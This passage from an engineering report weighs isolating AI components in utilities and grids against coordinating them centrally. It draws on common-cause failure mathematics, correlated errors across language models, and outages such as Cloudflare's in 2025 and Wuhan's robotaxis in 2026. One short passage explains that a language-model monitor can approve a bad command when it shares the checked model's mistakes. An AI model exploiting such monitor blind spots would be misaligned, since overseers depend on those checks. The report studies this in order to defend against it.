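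A one-way link has an advantage here because even a skilled intruder cannot send data backwards through it. Intruders can still get in by other routes, such as a supplier's laptop. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached Iranian centrifuge controllers that had no internet connection, probably on removable drives.

### What separation costs

Every crossing between networks adds delay. If the example utility's scheduler receives tank levels only once an hour, a tank can lose 400 cubic metres between readings with its pumps off, or gain 200 with its pumps at full rate. To be safe, the scheduler has to leave margins of those sizes at the bottom and top of the tank, which take up 600 of the 3,000 cubic metres above the emergency reserve. With readings every five minutes, the total margin shrinks to 50 cubic metres. Some grid controls have to react within hundredths of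 a second and cannot wait for a file transfer, so any AI that performs them has to run inside the control network.

Separation also requires duplicate equipment. The forecast and command described above need a second archive, servers at both ends of the one-way link and a collection program. If the utility built a separate set for each zone, it would have four of everything to update and repair. A small utility may not have the staff for this, and a neglected server in the intermediate network can give attackers a way in.

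Separating the connections may also leave each model with less training data. Suppose each zone has a major burst once every five years. Five years of data from one zone would give a scheduler about one example, while pooled data from all four zones would give it about four. The utility can pool copies of the data outside the control network without opening any path back in, but it then has to protect that pool as well.

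Finally, blocking remote access can slow the response to a failure. If the hilltop tank's fallback is an operator who has to drive there instead of logging in remotely, the AI component may be left with little or none of the tank's capacity to use. An automatic fallback controller at the tank avoids this problem because it needs no outside connection.

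## Shared models, cloud services and updates that make separate components fail together

Components separated by valves, firewalls and one-way links can still fail together because of something they share, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the example utility has closed the valves between its four zones and given each zone its own data network. All four pump schedulers may still be copies of one supplier's model, run in one cloud account and receive the same update on the same night. A faulty update could disable all of them within minutes.

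The strongest technical objection to building a system from narrow components is that shared dependencies can make them fail together. Besides the model and the cloud account, the schedulers might share training data, an electricity price feed, a login service, or a security certificate that expires everywhere on the same day.

### The beta-factor calculation

Reliability engineers describe the effect of sharing with a number called the beta factor, written β. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the similar components at once. If each of *n* components fails with probability *q* in a year, the probability that all of them fail in the same year is roughly

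β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ.

The term β*q* covers failures with a shared cause. The rest covers separate failures that happen to fall in the same year.

Suppose each of the example utility's four schedulers fails with probability 0.01 a year. If the failures are independent, β is zero and the probability that all four fail in the same year is 0.01⁴, or 0.00000001. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the probability is about 0.0005, roughly 50,000 times higher.

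| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that all four fail in a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 100 million years |
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| 50% | 0.005 | 200 years |

Even when β is very small, β*q* is larger than the rest of the formula. For AI components, β could also be 50%, if a model shared by all four schedulers caused half of their failures by going wrong in every zone during the same hot week. Adding a fifth scheduler would not help, because β*q* does not depend on the number of components.

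The difference is even larger than this comparison shows, because a shared cause can disable all four schedulers in the same hour. Four independent failures in one year would probably come months apart, so staff could repair each scheduler before the next one failed.

The formula is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component, while a real update might crash the schedulers in only three zones. β is also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently when they must be extremely reliable. To confirm that all four schedulers fail together only once in 100 million years, the utility would have to observe them for longer than that. Engineers therefore have to estimate β from what the components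 share.

### Independently written programs

One way to reduce β is to use different software in each component. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams independently write the same program. All the versions run at once, and a voting program accepts the majority's answer. With three versions, one can be wrong without changing the result.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million automated tests. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that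 more than one version failed in substantially more tests than independence would predict.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the particular problem the programmers had to solve. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described their work inaccurately.

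Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two versions of a program each fail on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures within the hard inputs are independent, both fail on a hundredth of those inputs, which is one input in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million that would result if their failures were independent across all inputs.

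Voting still helps in this example, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. With three independent versions, the majority would be wrong on about 3 inputs in a million, but the true figure is 280. Voting is therefore 3.6 times better than a single version, rather than 330 times. Course notes from the University of Washington similarly describe the possible benefit of N-version programming as additive, not multiplicative.

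The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be its cost, since several versions cost several times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. The extra versions improve reliability only if they contain different mistakes, and versions written by one language model may vary less than versions written by 27 people.

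### Different language models with the same wrong answers

Using models from several companies does not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using results from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from the AI platform Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

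When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. When 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, their errors were again strongly correlated.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the difference was fairly small, about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. The study's statistical model implies that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer in about 74% of the cases where both are wrong. An operator who chooses the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get less diversity than one who chooses two mediocre ones.

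Buyers also cannot see some similarities between models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Shared errors also weaken checks in which one language model judges the output of another. In the study, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. A runtime monitor built on a language model could approve a bad command for the same reason.

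These results apply only indirectly to pump schedulers. The study measured whether two models' wrong answers matched, not how often both models were wrong, and most schedulers are not language models. Still, models from two suppliers, trained on the same ten years of mild weather, could both underestimate demand in an unusually hot week.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, had an outage in which a single file disabled machines across its whole network. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). A configuration file lists the model's inputs, called features. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its entire network every few minutes because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

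Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which caused the query that generates the file to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for up to 200. The new file contained more than 200, so the software crashed when loading it. Customers began receiving errors at 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

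The fault was in the conventional software that prepared and loaded the model's inputs, not in the model's predictions. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which drew on outside monitoring, also traced the failures to the point where the bot filter tried to evaluate requests.

Cloudflare had taken a precaution against this kind of failure by changing the database one part at a time, but the file generated from the database went to every machine at once. The gradual change also made the problem harder to diagnose. The query that generated the file ran every five minutes, sometimes on a changed part of the database and sometimes on an unchanged one, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on unrelated systems, happened to fail at the same time.

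The company was also running two generations of its traffic software. The newer one returned errors, while the older one kept traffic moving but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also turned away many legitimate visitors. This difference reduced the damage but could not prevent the failure, because both generations relied on the same file.

The limit of 200 features was a safeguard against using too much memory. It caused an outage because the software had no safe response when a file exceeded it. If each machine had kept the previous file whenever it could not load a new one, traffic would probably have continued with a slightly outdated bot filter. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network.

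### The Wuhan robotaxi stoppage of 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped taxis, though police reported no injuries.

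The cause is still not public, and police spoke only of a suspected system failure. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed any details by late July. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had not explained the failure or said what it had changed since.

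The available evidence suggests that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's central computers. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a passenger recalls an automated message in the car attributing the problem to a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software. A Chinese commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), by 数智研究社, states that the cars lost contact with the cloud and automatically stopped where they were, but gives no source.

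If that account is correct, the cars all stopped because of a shared connection, even though each had its own sensors, computer and brakes. Nobody has reported an event on the roads that could explain it instead, such as the power cut that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over. A car that could do this without outside help would still have gone out of service, but it would not have blocked a traffic lane.

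Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Three ministries met in mid-April and demanded corrective measures, according to EVMagz (2026). Parashuraman (2026) writes that local authorities were ordered to inspect their own programmes and, citing Bloomberg, that China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. The halt prevented all companies from expanding, including Pony.ai and WeRide, which said their existing services were running normally.

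Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and began issuing permits again in some cities. Tessier (2026) notes in *Robotaxis en Chine* that these first permits covered only tests, and that each city still had to carry out its own safety assessment. In August, Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan.

New rules address the consequences of a lost connection. On 30 July, China issued its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles, which takes effect in July 2027. According to 数智研究社, the draft submitted for approval required a vehicle's onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. TechNode confirms that the final standard covers remote assistance. Since 30 October, Shanghai has required operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving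 Standards* (2026). These measures would be useful whatever caused the Wuhan stoppage, but because no cause has been published, other companies cannot check whether they have the same fault.

### Home solar panels and batteries

A similar risk exists on power grids, where manufacturers and energy companies can control large numbers of home solar panels and batteries through a few cloud accounts. The software that sends the commands may or may not use AI. Each device is far too small to affect the grid by itself, so people can easily overlook how much electrical capacity one account controls.

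Suppose 250,000 home batteries are each supplying 5 kilowatts during the evening peak when a faulty schedule makes them all charge at 5 kilowatts instead. The change is 10 kilowatts per home and 2.5 gigawatts in total, about equal to the generation shortfall on the Spanish and Portuguese grid six seconds before it collapsed. Dividing the grid into zones would not isolate the fault because the batteries are spread across every zone.

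A limit inside each battery can make such an error less dangerous. If every battery waits a random time of up to 15 minutes before carrying out a large change, the 2.5 gigawatts arrive at about 170 megawatts a minute. Power stations then have time to adjust, and the energy company may have time to cancel the command. However, the delay also slows the batteries' response when the grid urgently needs them. They could skip it when their own measurements show that the grid's frequency is falling and the command would help to raise it.

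The cloud account must not control the limit. If an update from that account can remove the limit from every battery, a single error can still affect them all.

### Staged updates and separate cells

In a staged update, the supplier installs a new version in one place, waits, and installs it elsewhere only if it works. The example utility could update one zone's scheduler and leave the other three on the old version for a week. A version that crashes immediately would then affect only one zone.

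A trial is much less likely to reveal faults that appear rarely. If a new version has a one in 50 chance of failing on any day, a week's trial has a 13% chance of revealing the fault, and a month's trial has a 45% chance. A trial in spring would not reveal a fault that appears only in very hot weather.

Data files also need staged rollouts, as the Cloudflare outage shows. In that outage, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors. If each new file had gone to 1% of the machines ten minutes before the rest, the test might have caught the bad file before it spread further. However, the bot filter on most machines would always have received its data ten minutes later.

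Delaying an update is more dangerous when the update fixes a security flaw, because an intruder can use the flaw in every zone that has not yet been updated. Suppliers therefore need a fast way to install urgent fixes everywhere, but a faulty fix can spread in the same way. The utility can reduce this risk by storing the previous version at each site, so that the local controller can restore it without connecting to the supplier.

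Cloud companies also limit failures by dividing a service into cells, which are complete copies that each serve some of the customers. Suppose a supplier runs pump schedulers for 40 utilities. A corrupted database could disable all 40 if they shared one system, but only four if the supplier divided them equally among ten cells, each with its own servers and database. The example utility could also ask the supplier to place its zones in different cells, so that one cell's failure would not disable all four of its schedulers.

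Cells do not protect against failures in anything they share. Cloudflare's traffic ran on many machines, but they all received the same file. Ten cells might also depend on one login service or one payment account. Cells also need more spare capacity in total than a single system, because a busy cell cannot use another cell's idle servers.

### Different suppliers and local operation

The example utility could buy schedulers for two zones from one supplier and for the other two from another. Under the earlier assumptions, a shared cause disables each supplier's pair with probability 0.0005 a year. If the suppliers had nothing in common, both pairs would fail in the same year with probability 0.00000025, which is 2,000 times lower than with a single supplier. But if one in ten of these failures comes from something that both suppliers use, such as the same cloud company, the probability is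 about 0.00005, which is only ten times lower than with a single supplier.

With two suppliers, the utility would also have supplier failures about twice as often, though most would affect only two zones. Staff would have to learn two systems, and the second supplier's product might be worse. To get any real benefit, the utility has to ask both suppliers which cloud services, base models and data they use. It should also ask them to report changes, because two independent products can come to depend on the same service when one supplier changes cloud companies.

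Local operation helps against a wider range of causes. If each zone has a conventional fallback controller, the pumps can keep running when commands from the scheduler stop arriving, whether because of a cloud failure, an expired certificate or a supplier's bankruptcy. The utility can test this by disconnecting the cloud service for a day. Local operation alone does not protect against wrong commands that arrive on time, so each zone still needs its runtime monitor.

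Identical fallback controllers can create a new common cause of failure. Suppose each has a fixed timetable that starts the pumps at full rate at midnight. When the cloud service fails, the four zones will overdraw their shared source, as they would with uncoordinated schedulers. The utility can avoid this by limiting each timetable to 500 cubic metres an hour.

Operators also need to plan the return to normal. When Cloudflare restored its service, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard and caused new delays until about 15:30. The example utility could reconnect its schedulers one zone at a time, which would also let operators check whether the first one was working before the others resumed control.

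### When one shared model may be better

A shared model can be worth its risks if it fails much less often than several different models would. A supplier with one model can spend its whole testing budget on it, train it on data from every customer, and correct a fault everywhere after finding it once. Using four different models divides the money and data among them, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that they may still fail together.

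Suppose the example utility can replace its four schedulers with one thoroughly tested model. The present schedulers each fail with probability 0.01 a year, and 5% of those failures have a shared cause. The new model would fail with probability 0.002 a year, but every failure would affect all four zones. Any given zone would lose its scheduler once in 500 years on average instead of once in 100, but the utility would lose all four at once every 500 years instead of every 2,000.

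The present schedulers cause an average of 0.038 failures a year that affect one zone and 0.0005 that affect all four. The shared model causes 0.002 a year that affect all four, which is 0.0015 more. The shared model therefore does less harm on average unless losing all four schedulers at once is more than about 25 times as harmful as losing one (0.038 divided by 0.0015).

If every zone has a reliable fallback controller, a total failure may cost little more than four times as much as a single one, mostly in higher electricity bills, and the shared model is clearly better. Without fallback controllers, staff would have to run the pumps by hand. Two operators could manage one or two zones that way, but the tanks in the others would run down, and the cost could easily exceed 25 times that of a single failure.

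The calculation also depends on the figure of 0.002, which is hard to confirm in advance. A supplier can test the model on past demand and simulated faults, but any flaw in the model that the tests miss will be present in all four zones.

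## What central coordination gains and what isolation costs

Even when nothing fails, firm boundaries limit how far zones can share spare capacity and information. Central control can therefore be both cheaper and safer.

### Dividing a scarce supply

Suppose repairs limit the example utility's source to 400 cubic metres an hour for one night. The tanks are already down to their emergency reserves, so each zone can use only what it receives. Demand in the four zones is 160, 120, 100 and 60 cubic metres an hour, which totals 440 and exceeds the supply by 40.

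The loss in each zone can be measured as the square of its shortfall. Squaring gives more weight to large shortfalls, which leave some homes with dry taps, than to small ones, which only lower the pressure a little. A zone that is 60 units short counts 36 times as much as one that is 10 units short.

If the zones exchange no data, the utility can give each a fixed quota of 100. A central controller can instead cut every zone by 10.

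| Zone | Wants | Receives with a quota | Loss | Receives with central control | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 100 | 3,600 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 400 | 110 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 440 | 360 | 4,000 | 400 | 400 |

The quota leaves 40 cubic metres an hour unused while zones 1 and 2 run short, and its loss is ten times as high as with equal cuts. Equal cuts give the lowest possible loss because the shortfalls must add up to at least 40, and evening out any two unequal shortfalls lowers the total loss. For example, replacing shortfalls of 5 and 15 with two of 10 reduces their combined loss from 250 to 200.

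Most of the gain comes from using the idle water. If the utility kept the quotas but passed zone 4's unused 40 to zone 1, the loss would fall from 4,000 to 800. Spreading the remaining shortfall evenly would reduce the loss by only another 400. A simple rule for reassigning unused quota would therefore achieve almost 90% of the gain from central control.

To find the best division, the central controller needed to know the source's yield, each zone's demand that night, and how much harm a shortfall would do in each zone. Equal cuts would be wrong if zone 4 contained a hospital. The controller also needed authority over all four zones, because the quota would have met the full demand of zones 3 and 4. If each zone belonged to a different company, the owners of those two might refuse the central division. Separate controllers can sometimes reach the same division by exchanging prices or limits,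 but they also need current data.

Bad data can cancel the advantage. Suppose zone 1 reports a demand of 200 instead of 160. The controller then cuts every zone by 20, which gives zone 1 more than it needs and leaves the other three 20 short each, for a loss of 1,200. Old data can do more damage. If the zones' demands shift to 60, 100, 120 and 160 and the controller still uses the earlier figures, the loss is 13,000. The loss under the fixed quota would still be 4,000, so the quota is a good fallback when the data stop arriving.

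### Savings in the Western Energy Imbalance Market

Utilities in the western United States share electricity through the Western Energy Imbalance Market. Each area of the grid has a balancing authority, which keeps supply equal to demand there and plans most of its generation in advance. Every five minutes, software run by CAISO, California's grid operator, searches for the cheapest way to cover the remaining gaps between supply and demand, including transfers between areas. The software uses conventional optimisation, not machine learning. The participants still operate their own grids, so the market is closer to a coordinator than to a central controller.

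The Western Energy Imbalance Market saved its participants $9.08 billion between 2014 and mid-2026, according to CAISO's *Western Energy Markets Quarterly Benefits Report debuts* (2026). About $460 million of that came in the second quarter of 2026, when participants' savings ranged from $0.8 million for a Californian irrigation district to $72 million for NV Energy in Nevada. CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Surpasses $8 Billion in Total Benefits Since Inception* (2026) reports total savings of $1.62 billion for 2025.

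Nobody can observe these savings directly, because that would require running the same day again without the market. CAISO instead calculates what each area would have spent if it had covered its own imbalance with its own power plants, cheapest first. Western EIM's *EIM Quarterly Benefit Report Methodology* (2026) sets out the calculation for each five-minute interval. Leaving out smaller items for reserve capacity and greenhouse gas payments, it is

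saving = cost without transfers − (actual generation cost + cost of transfers).

Suppose an area is 100 megawatts short. Its own spare plant costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run, and a neighbour sells power at $30. Importing the power saves $2,000 an hour, and the neighbour also profits if its plant costs less than $30 to run.

The estimated savings depend heavily on what is assumed to happen without the market. In one of Western EIM's examples, an area needs 10 megawatts more than planned. The market turns down 100 megawatts of local generation that costs $20 per megawatt-hour and imports 110 megawatts at $120. Compared with supplying the extra 10 megawatts locally at $20, the market would appear to lose $11,000 an hour. But the software selected the expensive imports because an overloaded line kept the cheap power from reaching customers, which would have happened without the market too.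 Western EIM therefore adds $10,000 to the cost without transfers and assumes that the extra 10 megawatts would have come from plants at $125. The market then saves $50 an hour. The correction is reasonable, but it changes the result by $11,050 an hour.

The calculation ignores most limits on power lines within an area, which makes managing without the market look easier than it would be and the savings look too small. But it also mostly assumes that neighbours would not arrange last-minute trades of their own, and it does not subtract the cost of joining and running the market, both of which probably make the savings look too large.

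Part of the saving also comes from the software improving each participant's own generation plan, rather than from sharing. A utility that submits a poor plan therefore appears to save more than one that submits a good plan. A better local scheduler could achieve this part of the saving without any connection to other areas.

CAISO has changed the method several times. Until late 2025, the calculation treated batteries like ordinary power plants, so a battery with little charge left could appear to cover a long shortage. The new method limits each battery to the energy it has stored, which raises the estimated cost of isolation. The $9.08 billion therefore combines quarters calculated under different rules, and CAISO, which calculates it, also runs the market. The figure is good evidence that sharing saves a lot of money, but the exact amount is uncertain.

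### Alaska Airlines and the national airspace

Alaska Airlines has used an AI planning tool called Flyways since 2021. It uses traffic, wind and weather data to suggest more efficient routes, and dispatchers decide whether to use them. The airline estimates that Flyways saves about a million gallons of fuel and tens of thousands of flying hours a year (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*).

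With roughly 1,500 flights a day, a million gallons is less than two gallons per flight. The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. A Boeing 737, the airline's main aircraft, burns very roughly 800 gallons an hour, so a million gallons is only about 1,250 hours of flying. Both figures come from the airline, and Rose describes no comparison with similar flights planned without the tool. The figures suggest that pooling data helps but are weak evidence of how much.

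The FAA has since given the developer of Flyways, Air Space Intelligence, an $875 million contract that includes the SMART planning tool. FAA head Bryan Bedford argues that the airspace is safe but poorly organised, because no FAA facility has a view of all of it at once. The FAA adds that weather, airport capacity and other data are in separate systems, so staff must use many screens and spreadsheets. As a result, the agency reacts to bottlenecks after they form, and the delays spread across the country.

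A regional view may not be enough to prevent congestion. Suppose an airport can land 30 aircraft an hour, and three regional centres each send it 12. That is light traffic for each centre, but together they send six more an hour than the airport can land. After three hours, 18 aircraft are waiting in the air and burning fuel. A planner with all three schedules could have kept those aircraft on the ground until the airport could land them.

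The FAA already has a national Command Center for this kind of planning, but its main software is decades old. The case for SMART is that a more complete picture and better forecasts would improve that planning.

Rose reports that sceptics doubt that technology that helps airline dispatchers can scale up to the busiest and most complex airspace in the world. One reason is that an airline plans only its own flights and can treat all other traffic as given. It saves fuel by moving a few flights to an emptier route, but that route fills up if every airline follows the same advice. The FAA would also have to decide whose flights should wait, much as the example utility's central controller takes water from zones 3 and 4 to help the others.

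Alaska's dispatchers also had doubts, but Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations, told Rose that the results quickly persuaded them. That is encouraging, but the question of scale remains. Daleo reports in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the FAA planned to begin with a smaller task, a demonstration covering only airspace at 24,000 feet and above. This leaves out the airspace close to airports, where limited runway capacity causes many of the delays.

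### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

A wider view can also prevent accidents. In August 2003, a local problem in Ohio grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, on a grid run with conventional control systems. Some areas had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost load at 61,800 megawatts and the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

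| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A generating unit at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shuts down |
| 14:02 | A line belonging to another utility, Dayton Power and Light, touches a tree and fails |
| 14:14 | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stops working |
| 14:54 | The backup server for the alarm software fails |
| 15:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines fails because of overgrown trees |
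| 15:39 | Smaller lines in northern Ohio begin to fail |
| 16:05:57 | Another major line, from Sammis to Star, disconnects, and the cascade speeds up |
| 16:10:46 to 16:12 | Parts of the north-eastern grid separate into islands |

FirstEnergy, the utility that served the Cleveland area, lost its alarms when the software stalled while processing an event, and its operators did not realise this for more than an hour. The program then moved to a backup server, still stalled, and 13 minutes later that server failed too. Technical staff knew about the server failures but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms still did not work.

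Other organisations had better information. FirstEnergy's computers continued to send accurate readings to a neighbouring utility, AEP, and to MISO, the organisation responsible for monitoring reliability across the region. AEP phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm. They relied on their outdated information and dismissed several such warnings.

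The Task Force's simulations suggest that operators with a working regional view would have had time to act. Just before 15:05, the grid could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible failures, but it lost that ability when the first major FirstEnergy line failed. An hour then passed before the Sammis–Star line disconnected. FirstEnergy did not routinely run the analysis that would have revealed the danger.

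A central coordinator can lose its view of one area because of a small gap in data from another. MISO could not fully assess FirstEnergy's condition until 16:04 because its state estimator was not receiving live data on the Dayton line that had failed at 14:02. Losing that line did not significantly affect power flows around Cleveland, but the missing data kept MISO's software from working properly.

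Better data alone might not have been enough. MISO and PJM, the coordinator of a neighbouring region, had no joint procedure for a problem near their shared border. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO full authority over it, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that MISO should have issued instructions anyway. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report by the North American reliability organisation NERC, also attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act rather than to the alarm software or the trees.

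The blackout also supports the case for isolation, because the connections between regions carried the failure far beyond Ohio. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its own system around Cleveland. That would have cut off some customers but kept the power on for tens of millions of others.

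Operators can choose to disconnect customers only if they know that the grid is in danger, so manual disconnection would also have required a better view of the grid. Automatic disconnection might not have, because equipment that disconnects customers when the voltage drops uses local measurements and could have worked without alarms, phone calls or a regional picture. The Task Force criticised FirstEnergy for lacking an adequate system of this kind in the Cleveland area.

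### Texas in February 2021

Texas had the opposite problem in February 2021, when its grid needed far more electricity from its neighbours than its connections could carry. Most of the state has its own grid, run by ERCOT, with only a few direct-current links to neighbouring grids. During a severe cold spell, power plants across Texas and nearby states froze or ran out of gas. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability organisation NERC, found that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages. Estimates of the cost to the Texan economy range from $80 billion to $130 billion. The inquiry does not list AI among the causes.

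ERCOT first ordered utilities to disconnect customers at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. As plants continued to fail, the grid's frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 megawatts of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid. Operators prevented this by disconnecting more customers. At the worst point, they had cut 20,000 megawatts of demand, but ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000.

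The same storm hit two neighbouring regions with much stronger connections. These were the territory of SPP, the grid operator for a group of states north of Texas, and MISO South, the southern part of MISO's territory.

| | ERCOT | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average generation unavailable | 34,000 MW for over two days | 20,000 MW for over four days | 14,500 MW for two days |
| Most demand cut because of a power shortage | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | 700 MW |
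| Duration of those cuts | Nearly three days | Just over four hours in total | Just over two hours |

SPP and MISO lost less generation than ERCOT, but the difference in power cuts was much larger. MISO imported power from the east, where the weather was milder, reaching nearly 13,000 megawatts at the peak, and passed some of it on to SPP. Without these imports, both regions would almost certainly have had to disconnect far more customers.

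The transfers and the widespread plant failures together overloaded parts of the transmission network, and MISO had to cut about 2,000 megawatts of demand in separate steps to protect it. MISO also reduced the power it was passing to SPP, whose own cuts then peaked at 2,718 megawatts. The connections had prevented a much larger shortage, but they also let a problem on MISO's lines cut off customers in SPP's territory.

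The Texas crisis began with power plant failures, not with the grid's isolation. Freezing equipment caused 44% of the plant failures across the three regions, and fuel problems caused another 31%. In 81% of the failures caused by freezing, the temperature was above the minimum the plant was supposed to withstand. Better-protected plants would have reduced the need for imports. The emergency power cuts also disconnected some of the gas facilities that supplied the plants, so part of the failure spread within Texas through the link between gas and electricity, which isolating the grid did not remove.

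The inquiry advised ERCOT to study building more links to the eastern and western grids, according to S&P Global (2021). The American Council on Renewable Energy, an industry group, estimated that each extra gigawatt of link capacity to the Tennessee Valley would have saved Texan consumers nearly $1 billion. But one gigawatt is 5% of the demand that ERCOT cut at the worst point, so Texas would have needed many such links to avoid the blackouts.

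More links to other grids would have helped Texas only if those grids had power to send. Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is need to prevent power outages* (2021) notes that imports would have made the Texan blackouts less severe but left less power for southern and midwestern states that were also short. A link is therefore less useful when both ends tend to run short at the same time.

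Suppose two grids are each 1,000 megawatts short on one day in 100 and have 1,000 megawatts to spare on all other days. If their shortages are independent, a 1,000-megawatt link leaves them short on only one day in 10,000. If half of each grid's shortages fall on the same days as the other's, both are short on one day in 200, and the link prevents only half of the shortages. A long link to a place with different weather can therefore be worth more than several short ones.

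The type of link also affects whether a disturbance spreads. Alternating-current lines pass on a disturbance immediately, while a direct-current link carries a set amount of power between grids that run independently. Texas is connected to its neighbours by direct-current links, so the fall in its frequency did not spread to them. More of these links would let Texas import more power without losing that protection, but they would not guarantee the supply. If an exporting region ran short and stopped sending power, ERCOT would have to replace it within minutes or disconnect customers.

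## Coordinating separate controllers

Separate controllers can share a limited water supply without a central controller. On the night when the example utility's source yielded only 400 cubic metres an hour, a simple rule for reassigning unused quota achieved almost 90% of the gain from central control. Separate controllers can achieve the rest by exchanging a few numbers, but an error in one of those numbers can then affect every zone.

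### Layered control on a power grid

Power grids have combined local and central control for decades. *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2019) describes three layers of control. Power companies schedule their own stations to follow expected demand. The national control room turns generation up or down to roughly balance supply and demand. Automatic controls on the generators correct the remaining imbalance from moment to moment.

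The automatic layer works without messages between controllers, because a power shortage anywhere on the grid lowers the frequency everywhere. The energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) describes the order of events. Large rotating generators first slow down, releasing some of their stored energy into the grid. Controls at power stations and batteries detect the falling frequency and raise output. Control room staff can then call on further reserves.

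Suppose ten power stations each add 20 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz that the frequency falls below 50, and another station producing 400 megawatts shuts down. The frequency settles at 49.8 hertz, where the ten stations supply the missing 400 megawatts. But the frequency is still too low, and each station has used 40 megawatts of its reserve. A few minutes later, the control room raises the setpoint of a cheap station with spare capacity by 400 megawatts. The frequency returns to 50 hertz, and the ten stations return to their earlier output and regain their full reserves.

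If the control room lost contact with the power stations, the grid would stay at 49.8 hertz, stable but less able to withstand a second failure. The coordinator therefore makes the grid cheaper to run and more resilient, but the grid can stay stable without it for the first few minutes after a failure.

### Dividing water by price

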